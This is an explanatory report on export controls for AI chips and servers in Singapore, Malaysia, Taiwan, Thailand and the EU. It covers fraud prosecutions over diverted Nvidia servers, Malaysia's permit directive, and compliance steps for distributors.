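Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, a fine or both. Each money-laundering charge carries up to 10 years, a fine of up to S$500,000 or both. Fraudulent trading carries up to seven years. Superphi and NJ Global Financial face fines of up to S$1 million or twice the criminal proceeds, whichever is higher. If the court counted the full value of the servers as proceeds, the fines could total more than $200 million.

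### How a paid supplier can be the victim of fraud

Dell, Super Micro and Asus could be victims of fraud even though nobody has alleged that Aperia failed to pay for their servers. Under Singapore law, broadly, a person acts fraudulently by intending to deceive someone in order to gain an advantage or cause harm. Obtaining servers that the supplier would not knowingly have sold for resale could be such an advantage. The supplier also risks a US investigation if the servers reach China. Prosecutors have not accused any of the three suppliers or Nvidia of wrongdoing, according to The Edge Singapore.

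The central evidence is what the buyer told the supplier about the end user. Prosecutors can compare those statements with Aperia's resale contracts, invoices and shipping papers. They do not have to trace a server to Beijing or prove that US law required a licence. If Aperia International told Dell that it was the end user when it already planned to sell the servers to Superphi, the statement was false even if the servers never left Singapore.

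Fraud charges can also help with sales billed in Singapore when the goods go elsewhere. Nvidia billed about 22% of its revenue in Singapore in one quarter, but less than 1% involved goods delivered there. The Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers exports from Singapore and some brokering. A fraud charge could in principle cover a false statement made in Singapore about servers shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

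The charges against Shi, Superphi and NJ Global Financial depend on prosecutors proving that Aperia obtained the servers by fraud. If it did, the servers are proceeds of crime, and a company that buys them with reasonable grounds to believe this commits a separate offence.

### Before a distributor signs an end-user statement

Under the EAR, the end user is the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods, not an intermediary. A distributor that buys servers for resale is therefore not normally the end user, even if it imports and pays for them.

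Suppose a distributor in Singapore orders 50 servers and the manufacturer sends it an end-user form.

| What happens | Has the distributor committed fraud? |
|---|---|
| It names itself although it already has an order from a customer in Malaysia | Probably, if it knew what the form meant and intended to deceive the manufacturer |
| It names the Malaysian customer, which has secretly promised the servers to someone else | No, if it believed the customer |
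| A clerk enters the wrong company from the distributor's group | No, if it was a genuine mistake |
| It plans to use the servers itself but sells them a year later, after losing its main client | Probably not, because the statement was true when the distributor made it. The sale may still need a BIS licence and the manufacturer's consent |
| It says truthfully that it will rent the servers to a Chinese company | No. The manufacturer must decide whether US law allows the sale |

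If the plan changes before delivery, the distributor should correct the form in writing. Section 424B also covers failing to disclose information, and a contract that requires the buyer to report a new end user might create a legal duty to do so.

People other than the signatory can also face charges. Prosecutors have charged Lim, who was in charge of finance, with the same conspiracy as the head of sales. Finance staff often see the resale invoice that contradicts the end-user form, so they need a way to stop an order.

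A company buying from a distributor should ask whether the manufacturer knows about the resale. If the distributor says it had to name itself as the end user to get the servers, the buyer has good reason to believe the distributor lied to get them.

Since February 2024 Singapore has had a separate offence of rash money laundering, which can cover someone who has suspicions about money but passes it on without asking further questions. The defendant in one of the first cases allegedly did this, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two individuals to be charged for money laundering offences* (2026). Prosecutors have not used this offence against Shi, but it could apply to a reseller that does the same with servers.

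### What fraud charges cannot reach

A fraud charge requires a dishonest statement or omission. If a data centre truthfully tells its supplier that it will keep the servers in Singapore, and later rents them to a Chinese company, it has deceived nobody. Before November 2026, such rental was generally legal under US law too. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* names Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent among the Chinese companies that data centres could serve in this way. Fraud charges have the same limit when a supplier asks no questions, because the customer has no need to lie.

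Prosecutors also depend on the supplier for evidence. When the authorities investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company now on the US Entity List, they needed foreign records to check what it had declared, but received little from Super Micro or the US government. The police and prosecutors concluded that they did not have enough evidence to establish whether a former Megaspeed executive had committed an offence over those declarations. Such cases are much easier to prove when the supplier keeps its end-user forms and can produce them quickly.

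A fraud case comes after the sale. In the Aperia case, the alleged false statements continued for more than a year before the first arrests. A permit requirement would at least give officials a chance to examine a shipment before it left Singapore.

### Singapore's response to the November 2026 rule

Singapore had announced no new export rule of its own by early December 2026, although its companies now need US licences for most purchases of controlled chips. Two of its ministries said on 17 November that they were studying the US controls and talking to affected companies (CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls*). Singapore and the US then agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to US technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*. They have not said what these arrangements will be.

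Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore still did not enforce other countries' export controls but could help US officials carry out checks there. He added that the government knows how data centres in Singapore use their advanced chips (The Straits Times, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

For distributors, the more immediate change is that suppliers want more information. A PwC customs specialist reports in The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* that shipments are stalling while companies gather it. A buyer that falsely promises its supplier not to rent to Chinese customers could face a fraud charge in Singapore, even though the rental breaks no Singapore export rule.

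## Malaysia: export permits for US-origin AI chips and planned disclosure by data centres

Many of the servers that companies buy through Singapore go on to Malaysia, where the law mainly controls exports of AI hardware. Since 14 July 2025, the Malaysian government has required a permit to export advanced AI chips or route them through the country. Anyone may import and use these chips without a permit. After the scandal over the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed in November 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, promised a law that would make data centres report the controlled chips they bring in.

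The permit requirement is based on the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) administers through an official called the Strategic Trade Controller.

### How the Strategic Trade Act works

Like Singapore's law, the Act combines a list of controlled goods with a catch-all control. The *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (Parliament of Malaysia, 2010) sets out its main provisions, and the *Strategic Trade (Amendment) Act 2017* (Parliament of Malaysia, 2017) changed several of them.

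**Listed goods**

The minister decides which goods are on the Strategic Items List by publishing an order in the official gazette. If it is unclear whether a product is on the list, the Controller decides.

Nobody may export, tranship or bring in transit a strategic item without a permit, whatever its intended use. The Act gives these terms specific meanings:

- **Export** is taking goods out of Malaysia, causing someone else to do so, or loading them for that purpose.
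- **Transhipment** is unloading goods in Malaysia and loading them again for another country, under a transport document that covers the whole journey.
- **Transit** is bringing goods into Malaysia in order to take them out again, even if they never leave the ship. It does not include a foreign ship that merely passes through Malaysian waters under international law.

Since the 2017 amendment, goods count as exported once customs has cleared them at the last checkpoint or they are aboard a ship or aircraft about to leave. Officers can therefore treat a shipment as an illegal export while it is still in port.

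**Permits**

MITI can ask an applicant for an end-use statement and further documents. If the documents do not arrive in time, the application lapses. A permit can carry conditions, and its holder is not allowed to let another company use it.

MITI can also withdraw a permit on national security grounds. The minister decides what national security requires, and under the Act no one can challenge that decision in court.

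The minister may also name "restricted" and "prohibited" end users. An exporter needs a special permit to supply a restricted end user and may not supply a prohibited one. These rules apply even to unlisted goods, so a distributor must check its customers against the Malaysian end-user list as well as the American ones.

**Brokers**

Brokering means arranging or making a sale of goods from one foreign country to another. A broker of strategic items must register with the authorities if it knows or suspects that the goods are for weapons of mass destruction, or if officials have told it so. Each registration lasts a year. Companies that only provide transport, finance, insurance or advertising do not have to register.

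The broker rules apply only to listed goods, so a trader in Johor that buys AI servers in Taiwan and has them shipped straight to Thailand usually has no duties under the Malaysian Act. It still needs a US licence.

**The catch-all power in section 12**

Section 12 covers goods that are not on the list. If officials have told an exporter that such goods will or may be used for a "restricted activity", or if the exporter knows or has reason to believe this, the exporter must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping. The authorities then decide whether the shipment can go ahead and whether it needs a permit.

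A restricted activity is one that supports nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems. Taking part in transactions with people engaged in such activities also counts. Section 12 originally covered only exports, and the 2017 amendment added transhipment and transit.

### What Directive No. 1/2025 requires

In June 2025 there were reports that a Chinese company was training a language model on Nvidia hardware in Malaysia. MITI responded that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under the Act, according to Malay Mail's *Miti reviewing trade compliance* (2025). Less than four weeks later, the ministry used section 12 to control them. Reuters's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) attributes the change to pressure from Washington.

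The details are in MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), which took effect on 14 July 2025 and has no end date.

**Which chips it covers**

The directive has its own product codes, which contain a "U" for "unlisted". The code for chips, 3U090, has the same limits for TPP and performance density as paragraphs a and b of the US entry 3A090, and the same exclusion for weaker chips that are not meant for data centres. The H100 is well above the limit. Malaysia did not copy the US paragraph on high-bandwidth memory.

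MITI's announcement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), refers only to US-origin chips, but the directive contains no such limit, as the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners notes in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). A distributor should therefore classify a chip by its performance, which also avoids having to decide whether a chip designed in California and made in Taiwan is "of US origin".

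**Servers and boards**

Code 4U090 covers any server or board that contains a covered chip, including a complete H100 server and the board inside it that holds eight H100s.

Further codes ending in ".u" work like the ".z" paragraphs in the US rules. Oddly, several of these "unlisted" codes describe products that are already on the Strategic Items List and so need a permit anyway. Baker McKenzie advises exporters to check the list as well as the directive. If a server is on the list because of its encryption functions, its exporter needs a permit under section 9, regardless of what the exporter knows about the end use.

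**Who has to notify MITI**

The duty applies to "any person who intends to export, tranship or bring in transit" a covered product. The directive is addressed to exporters, intermediary companies and freight forwarders.

| Company | Does it have to notify MITI? |
|---|---|
| A distributor that sends servers abroad | Yes, as the exporter |
| A trader that routes servers from Taiwan to Indonesia through a Malaysian port | Yes, for transit or transhipment |
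| A freight forwarder or carrier | Possibly, because loading goods for export counts as exporting. The exemption for transport companies applies only to brokering |
| A company that imports servers and uses them in Malaysia | No |
| A colocation operator whose tenant removes its servers | Only if the operator itself arranges to send them abroad |

The directive does not specify how an exporter and its carrier should divide the work. The exporter should normally file, because it has most of the information. The carrier can protect itself by asking for a copy of MITI's answer before loading the goods.

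**The 30 days' notice**

An exporter must notify MITI at least 30 days before the goods leave. According to MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, it does this by emailing an AI Chip Assessment form. MITI then replies by email to say whether the shipment needs a permit. The guideline sets no deadline for the reply, so an exporter should not assume it can ship once the 30 days have passed.

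A company should also send the form if it cannot tell whether its product exceeds the limits. The directive applies in Malaysia's free zones too. Companies with an internal compliance programme can apply for a permit covering several shipments, but MITI decides case by case.

**What the exporter files**

The form asks for:

- the exporter's details and a contact person;
- the chip model, manufacturer, country of origin, product code and number of units;
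- the end user's name, address and country, whether it is a military body, and whether any authority has sanctioned or flagged it;
- what the end user will do with the chips;
- the ports, final destination, dates and carrier;
- technical data sheets, the ECCN and any US re-export licence.

Before sending the form, the exporter should do KYC checks and look for red flags. MITI's examples are large deals with new or unknown companies, shell companies as buyers, goods sent to a free zone with no clear onward destination, and orders for more chips than a data centre seems to need. Most of these resemble the red flags BIS published two months before the directive.

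If MITI decides that the shipment needs a permit, the exporter must apply for one and enclose a re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export control classification. Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but because of this requirement, an exporter that lacks a required US licence cannot complete its Malaysian application.

### Penalties under the Act

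The same maximum penalties apply to exporting listed goods (other than arms) without a permit and to failing to give notice under section 12. One ringgit (RM) is worth about $0.24.

| Offence | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful export or failure to notify, done intentionally or knowing it was unlawful | 10 years in prison, a fine of RM10 million, or both | Fine of RM20 million |
| The same, without that intent or knowledge | 5 years in prison, a fine of RM5 million, or both | Fine of RM10 million |
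| Letting another company use a permit | 3 years in prison, a fine of RM3 million, or both | Fine of RM5 million |
| A permit holder's failure to keep the required records | 2 years in prison, a fine of RM1 million, or both | Fine of RM2 million |

In the first two rows, "knowledge" means knowing the law, not knowing where the chips are going. A manager who has never heard of the directive can still face up to five years in prison.

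Most of these figures were minimum sentences in the 2010 bill. Parliament changed them to maximums in 2017, partly to make trade easier, so older summaries of the Act can be badly out of date.

Malaysia's fines are low relative to the value of large shipments. Forty H100 servers cost about $11.2 million, and the highest fine for a company is about $4.9 million. The maximum US civil penalty for the same shipment would be twice its value, or about $22.4 million. But Malaysian officers can also seize the servers, and a court can ban a convicted company from holding export permits, even for life. Such a ban would probably harm a distributor more than the fine.

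With the public prosecutor's written consent, an officer may offer to settle ("compound") some offences without a trial for up to half the maximum fine. The ministry listed these offences in regulations it issued in 2022.

### Example: a Johor distributor with 100 servers

In December 2026, a Johor distributor with no US parent company orders 100 H100 servers from a maker in Taiwan. It plans to install 60 in a rented data centre nearby and send the other 40 to a customer in Thailand.

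| Step | Malaysian permit | US licence |
|---|---|---|
| Importing 100 servers | No, but the customs declaration must be true | Yes, for the reexport to Malaysia |
| Installing 60 for its own use | No | No further licence, if the first one covers this use |
| Selling some of the 60 to another Malaysian company | No | Generally yes, for an in-country transfer |
| Renting the 60 to a restricted-country company | No | Depends on the amount of computing power and the terms of the first licence |
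| Sending 40 to Thailand | Yes, according to MITI | Yes, for the reexport to Thailand |

**The servers that stay**

Malaysian law has little effect on the 60 installed servers. Their combined TPP is about 7.6 million, below the 12 million at which the November 2026 rule restricts remote use. The distributor may still be unable to rent them to a Chinese company, because BIS can attach conditions to the licence they arrived under, and other chips at the site could push the total over the limit.

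**The servers that leave**

The distributor should apply for the US licence for Thailand first, since it will need a copy for the Malaysian permit. A licence to bring servers into Malaysia does not allow anyone to send them on to another country.

An exporter that wants to ship on 1 March 2027 must email MITI's form by 30 January. Waiting until then would leave little or no time to apply for the permit, so sending the form in early January would be safer. The exporter should keep MITI's reply even if no permit is needed.

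If the distributor already has its Thai customer when it places the order, the manufacturer can send the 40 servers directly from Taiwan to Thailand. That shipment needs a US licence but no Malaysian permit. If the distributor instead imports all 100 servers into Malaysia, it must tell BIS about the Thai customer when it applies for the first licence.

### A power meant for weapons of mass destruction

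The directive requires notice only if the exporter knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips are for a restricted activity. Most buyers want AI servers to run chatbots, recommend videos or analyse business data. An exporter with such a buyer could conclude from the directive that it has nothing to report.

MITI takes a different view. Its announcement covered "all" exports of high-performance US chips, and in its guideline the ministry asks for the form whenever a product exceeds the limits. In November 2026 the ministry repeated that anyone exporting such chips must have a permit, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*.

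Rahmat Lim & Partners think an exporter who neither knows of nor suspects a weapons use does not have to give notice, on a plain reading. Baker McKenzie also questions whether notice is required for exports to Chinese technology companies for ordinary commercial use.

The law firms' reading fits the text better, but prosecutors would have some arguments against it. The Act covers goods that "may" be used for a restricted activity, which is a lower standard than the directive's "likely". The directive also describes advanced AI chips as goods that may be used in this way. Prosecutors could argue that this description informed every exporter of the danger, and that section 12 therefore applies even to exporters who suspected nothing.

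MITI used clearer wording a few weeks later in *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 2/2025* (2025), which covers other goods. There, the Controller expressly "informs" traders that the items may be used in a restricted activity. The AI chip directive has no such sentence, and its separate test of knowledge or suspicion would make little sense if every exporter already counted as informed.

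The practical choice for a distributor is to send the form. It costs little and takes 30 days, while testing the law firms' interpretation in court could lead to a prison sentence.

**Are AI chips on the Strategic Items List yet?**

MITI could end the uncertainty by adding the chips to the list, because listed goods need a permit whatever their use. The minister can do this by order, without a vote in Parliament. MITI said in July 2025 that it was reviewing the idea.

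There is no sign that Malaysia has added AI chips to its list of strategic goods. The latest amendment to the list in MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* took effect on 2 June 2025, six weeks before the July 2025 directive. Malaysia's entry in the World Trade Organization's database, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), notified on 17 July 2026, still describes AI chips as "unlisted strategic goods". The law firm Donovan & Ho mentions proposals to amend the Act itself in 2026. In November ministers were still citing the directive as the basis for the permit.

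Exporters have needed a permit since July 2025. *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) gives this date, but the same report in The Straits Times, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), dates the measure to July 2026. An exporter that relied on the wrong date could overlook a year of shipments.

### Speedmatrix and the lack of controls on imports

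Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, rents space in Malaysian data centres and brings in its own servers. BIS put both companies on the Entity List in November 2026.

On 10 November, before the listing, Johari said that Malaysia was not investigating Speedmatrix because it had no credible evidence and no formal request from a foreign authority. Two days later he told reporters that if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, "then I cannot see what law that we need to use".

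This was a largely correct description of Malaysian law. The Strategic Trade Act controls goods that leave the country or pass through it. A company that imports 10,000 chips, installs them in Johor and rents them all to a customer in China over a network has exported no hardware. Adding the chips to the Strategic Items List would not change this.

Data centres also do not have to tell the government who their users are. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* cites an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. It also reports that Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some know-your-customer (KYC) information and limits Chinese customers to 49% of the partners' business. At that time, a Malaysian operator could therefore have stricter duties under its contract with Nvidia than under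 Malaysian law.

The lack of an import permit also makes the export permit harder to enforce. Officials need to know how many servers arrived, and who received them, to find out whether any have left the country illegally. Johari told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked the US government for a list of buyers.

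### What the government has done since

**Checks on Speedmatrix**

On 13 November, a day after Johari's remark, MITI said it was working with customs to find out whether any of Speedmatrix's chips had left the country and, if so, whether the exports were legal. It denied having "cleared" the company. Its officials had visited data centres Speedmatrix used, but only as part of regular monitoring, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. A distributor should therefore not treat a past MITI visit as proof that a customer is reliable.

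MITI also pointed to the Customs Act 1967 as a law that could apply, under which giving customs false information about AI chips is a serious offence. This offence may be easier to prove than a breach of the Strategic Trade Act, since prosecutors would not have to show any link to weapons.

Johari's statements about re-exports are hard to reconcile. On 12 November he said people had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then sent them abroad, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026, in Chinese). Six days later he said he had seen no documents showing that tenants had traded their chips. He wanted to see the shipping manifests first because "we cannot simply accuse", according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*.

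Manifests will help only if someone declared the chips honestly, and in the US cases the papers often described AI hardware as ordinary computer parts. Counting the servers still in the data centres and checking the count against the supplier's sales records would provide better evidence. By late November the agencies were still verifying, and MITI had announced no finding of wrongdoing.

**Advice on blacklisted companies**

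On 24 November MITI said that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority, the government's investment agency, would write to all data centre operators, advising them not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven companies that BIS had just listed. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* reports MITI as saying that two of the seven, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, are Malaysian.

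This is advice, and the ministry cited no penalty for ignoring it. It is also broader than the Entity List, which does not by itself prohibit renting a room to a listed company. But an operator that keeps a listed tenant risks breaking US law, for example by servicing or storing servers that it knows were supplied illegally. Before ending a lease, the operator should check that the contract allows it, because a letter of advice may not release it from its obligations.

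**Compliance with the US rule**

Malaysia says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls but expects companies to take them into account. Its ministers put this more strongly after the November 2026 rule. Johari said on 18 November that operators should comply with the US rules, and the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said a week later that "we will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

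Data centres accounted for RM123.5 billion, or 35%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Bankers told The Straits Times in mid-November that about half of all financing deals for new data centres were on hold.

CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that the Malaysian government plans to inform all 117 approved data centre projects of the US requirements. By 24 November it had not issued an official notice, because it was still asking the US government about licensing and services to third parties. Operators have reason to act before the notice arrives, because the US rule is already in force. Those that provide large amounts of computing power to restricted-country companies have until about mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

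**Disclosure by data centres**

Johari wants data centres to disclose who operates them, where they are, how much electricity they use and how many graphics processors (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) they import. MITI also intends to collect information about the data centres' customers. The duty to report chips will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls.

Electricity figures could help officials check how many chips a data centre has. If a site declares 1,000 H100 servers but uses only 3 megawatts when they would need about 10, most of the servers are idle or somewhere else. High consumption is weaker evidence that the chips are still there, because servers the operator would not have to declare could be using the electricity.

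Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian research firm MBSB Research, thinks customer information will be difficult to collect. Most operators have signed confidentiality agreements, so Tan recommends a secure and confidential reporting system. Since colocation operators usually cannot see who rents their tenants' chips, the law will have to cover the tenants as well.

**The data centre bill**

Johari says the disclosure requirements will become law. The Digital Ministry is drafting a Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill and expects to bring it to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, is also considering a duty to report incidents such as flood damage, so the bill will probably cover more than chips.

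The government has not published the bill's text or any penalties. Until the bill becomes law, operators can prepare by recording the serial number, location and owner of each controlled server as it arrives. Tenants should also record where their customers and those customers' ultimate parent companies are headquartered, since they already need this information to comply with the US rule.

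## Taiwan, Thailand and the European Union: three other ways of licensing AI servers

Malaysia requires permits for AI chips under a catch-all power, because the chips are not on its control list. The European Union (EU) has put powerful AI chips on its list. Taiwan plans to do the same but had not done so by early December 2026. Thailand's trade control law deals with weapons of mass destruction, and the country has drawn attention mainly because of the Super Micro case.

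### Taiwan: permits for strategic high-tech commodities

Taiwanese companies design or assemble most of the world's AI servers. Under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act, they need a permit to export "strategic high-tech commodities", which are mainly listed dual-use goods. The International Trade Administration, part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, issues the permits.

**Are AI servers on the list?**

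AI chips do not yet put a server on Taiwan's list of dual-use goods. Taiwan adopted the EU's dual-use list in 2009, according to BIS's *Taiwan Export Control Information*, and now revises its own version. The 18 additions the ministry proposed in November 2025 concerned 3D printing, chipmaking equipment and quantum computers, Taipei Times (2025) reported. A server may still be on the list for another reason, such as its encryption functions, so the exporter still has to classify it.

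**What the exporter of a listed product files**

The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) require an applicant to submit:

- the application form and the transaction documents;
- a certificate from the importing country's government, or a written assurance of the end use from the foreign buyer or end user;
- for imported goods, the re-export approval of the country they came from, if that country requires one.

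The exporter must declare the end use and end user truthfully. If Taiwan lists AI servers, a distributor that re-exports them will have to enclose any US licence it needs, as in Malaysia.

A permit normally lasts six months and can cover several shipments. It can last two years for exports to countries that belong to all four international control regimes, or to a regular customer outside the "restricted areas". A company with an approved compliance programme can get a three-year permit for several countries and buyers, but it must send the authorities a review of its own controls every year.

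Exporters must keep their documents for five years. Officials may also ask where the goods eventually went, and the exporter may not refuse to answer.

**Destinations and penalties**

In Taiwan, listed goods need a permit for nearly every destination, but the penalty depends on where they go. *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (2012), published when the government was considering a change to China's status, described prison terms for unlicensed exports to restricted areas. Taiwan now restricts exports of 12 categories of chipmaking equipment to China, according to the International Energy Agency. To make unlicensed AI server exports to China a crime, the ministry would presumably have to add the servers to the list and treat China as a restricted area for them.

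The maximum criminal penalty is five years in prison, a fine of NT$3 million (about $95,300) or both, according to Law.asia's *A tougher regulatory framework*. The authorities can instead impose an administrative fine or suspend or cancel the company's registration as an importer and exporter. The criminal fine is less than the price of one H100 server, so a distributor has more to fear from prison or the loss of its registration.

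**Unlisted goods and restricted parties**

Taiwan has had a catch-all control on end uses and end users since January 2004. Its export controls have mainly served to stop the spread of weapons. The ministry said in November 2026 that Taiwan should also have controls based on national security, according to UDN's *出口管制擬升級？* (2026, in Chinese). The existing catch-all is therefore unlikely to cover an export to a customer in China that wants to train a commercial chatbot.

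In June 2025 Taiwan's International Trade Administration added Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and several of their subsidiaries to its list of restricted parties. Taiwanese companies must apply for a permit before exporting to them (CNN, 2025). A Taiwanese company therefore needs a permit to export an AI server to Huawei, but may not need one to export the same server to an unlisted company in Shenzhen.

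The administration did not publicly announce the change, according to Taipei Times (2025), which found it in an updated list on the agency's website. By November 2026 the list named more than 11,660 companies, organisations and people. Exporters should check it again shortly before each shipment, since a customer may have been added after placing its order.

### The 130 servers ordered for a Taiwanese data centre

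Taiwanese prosecutors have had to use other laws against people who send AI servers to China. In May 2026 prosecutors in the port city of Keelung sought to detain three people suspected of forging documents to export Super Micro servers. Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026) calls the case Taiwan's first crackdown on semiconductor smuggling.

On 24 August the same office announced charges against nine people. Eight are charged with breach of trust and forgery over 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips. Breach of trust means betraying someone whose affairs you handle, such as an employer. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), the defendants include a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch, the chief executive of a distributor and a project manager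 at the data centre company Chief Telecom.

**How the order passed the checks**

To buy these servers, a company had to be on an Nvidia list of approved customers and document the end user and end use. Resale was prohibited. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from Nvidia and Super Micro also had to inspect the site.

Prosecutors say that two men at Flying Tiger Technology, a server sales company, got the company onto the approved list and named it as the end user. The servers were supposedly going into space rented from Chief Telecom, but the defendants allegedly knew that the site had too little electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers.

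The Nvidia manager, surnamed Chang, and one of the Super Micro employees allegedly took "unsuspecting" colleagues to the data centre and hid the fact that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space, according to TNW's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026). Chang then reported the inspection as complete, and Super Micro approved the sale. Prosecutors want a five-year sentence for Chang.

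BIS recommends getting a written statement about power from the data centre, but that statement might have been worthless here because one of the accused worked for the data centre. An inspector could have asked for the signed lease and compared the site's contracted electricity supply with the load of 130 servers.

**Where the servers went**

| Transaction | Servers | Outcome, according to prosecutors |
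|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | Delivered to Chinese buyers |
| Second | 64 | Delivered to Chinese buyers |
| Third | 64 | 8 went to Chinese buyers through Japan and Hong Kong. The authorities seized 56 |

Fifty of the 66 servers in the first two transactions travelled through Indonesia. Taipei Times (2026) reports that the last 56 servers were bound for a company in Japan, but customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped them. The same route had already led to Hong Kong, a risk that a seller who treats Japan as a safe destination would have missed.

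The man who ran Flying Tiger, whom the authorities are still looking for, allegedly received more than $21.2 million from the resale of the 74 servers, or about $286,000 per server. According to TNW, a B300 server costs around $1 million in China, close to double the American price.

The ninth defendant allegedly issued false invoices that hid some of the proceeds and took about NT$39 million ($1.2 million) out of the distributor. Prosecutors have charged him, the distributor's chief executive and one of the Super Micro managers with a more serious form of breach of trust under Taiwan's securities law. These remain allegations. Nobody has accused Nvidia as a company of wrongdoing, and prosecutors described both Nvidia's and Super Micro's internal controls as rigorous.

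As in Singapore, the charges depend on deception.

### Taiwan's plan to list AI servers and chips

The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in October 2026 that Taiwan would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to its export-control list, but he gave no date. Shipping them to China without permission would then become a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* (2026).

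The plan follows from a trade agreement that Taiwan and the United States signed in February 2026. According to the ministry, Taiwan promised to:

- stop advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, machine tools and advanced computing products from reaching China, Russia, Iran and North Korea;
- bring its rules into line with US ones, including the foreign direct product rule;
- enforce the controls with administrative and criminal penalties.

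The ministry also wants the controls to cover intangible technology. It has acknowledged that Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, which border controls do not stop. Adding servers to the list would not by itself prevent this.

On 6 December the ministry was still studying the measures and talking to companies, according to NOWnews' *美緊盯輝達晶片走私！* (2026, in Chinese). The ministry said that several diversion cases were under investigation and that it had held 18 briefings on export controls during the year. Smaller companies may need these briefings most, since the ministry says many have no internal compliance programme.

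**Who applies for the US licence?**

Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs says that when a Taiwanese factory makes servers to order, the US customer applies to BIS for the licence (UDN, *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了*, 2026). This explanation fits contract manufacturers but does not help a distributor that buys servers in Taiwan and resells them abroad on its own account. No US customer is involved in that case, so the distributor has to find out for itself whether it needs a licence. A manufacturer should ask its customer for a copy of the licence before shipping, since shipping without a licence may put both companies in breach of the EAR.

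### Thailand: a weapons law and an unnamed buyer

Thailand controls dual-use goods under its Trade Controls on Weapons of Mass Destruction Related Items Act of 2019, which the Department of Foreign Trade administers. The Act's catch-all control applies to goods that may contribute to such weapons and, like Singapore's, is unlikely to cover servers for ordinary commercial AI.

A distributor in Bangkok should still ask the department to confirm how it classifies the server, and keep the reply. It should also find out who will use the hardware, because otherwise it cannot rule out a weapons use. The US licence is the bigger obstacle in practice, and since November 2026 companies generally need one to bring controlled servers into Thailand as well. Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reports that Nvidia has gone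 further and told server makers to suspend deliveries there.

**What is known about "Company-1"**

The US Justice Department calls the buyer in the Super Micro case only "Company-1". In May 2026 Bloomberg identified it as OBON Corp, a Bangkok company with links to Thailand's national AI initiative.

AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) attributes the name to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately reach OBON for comment. Alibaba, which Bloomberg named as one of the final customers, told Reuters that it had no business ties with OBON, Super Micro or the brokers in the indictment, and that it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

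Ting-Wei Sun's guilty plea does not publicly identify Company-1 or the Chinese companies that received the servers, and the March indictment charged no Thai company.

A supplier that receives an order from OBON should treat the report as a red flag, though not necessarily as proof, and resolve it with documents that the buyer's own staff did not produce. Links to a government programme are not enough to resolve it, because they give little indication of where the servers will be in six months.

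### The European Union: listed chips and national licences

Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the Dual-Use Regulation, applies in all member states. Its Annex I lists the goods that need an authorisation for export to any destination outside the EU. The authority in the exporter's own country grants the authorisation. For some close partners, such as Japan and the United States, a general authorisation covers many listed goods, but an exporter must check that its product qualifies and register if its national authority requires it.

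**The entries for chips and computers**

The EU normally copies its control list from international regimes that work by consensus, so one member can block a change. After reports that Russia was blocking changes, EU member states agreed on additional controls, which appear in Annex I under numbers in the 500s.

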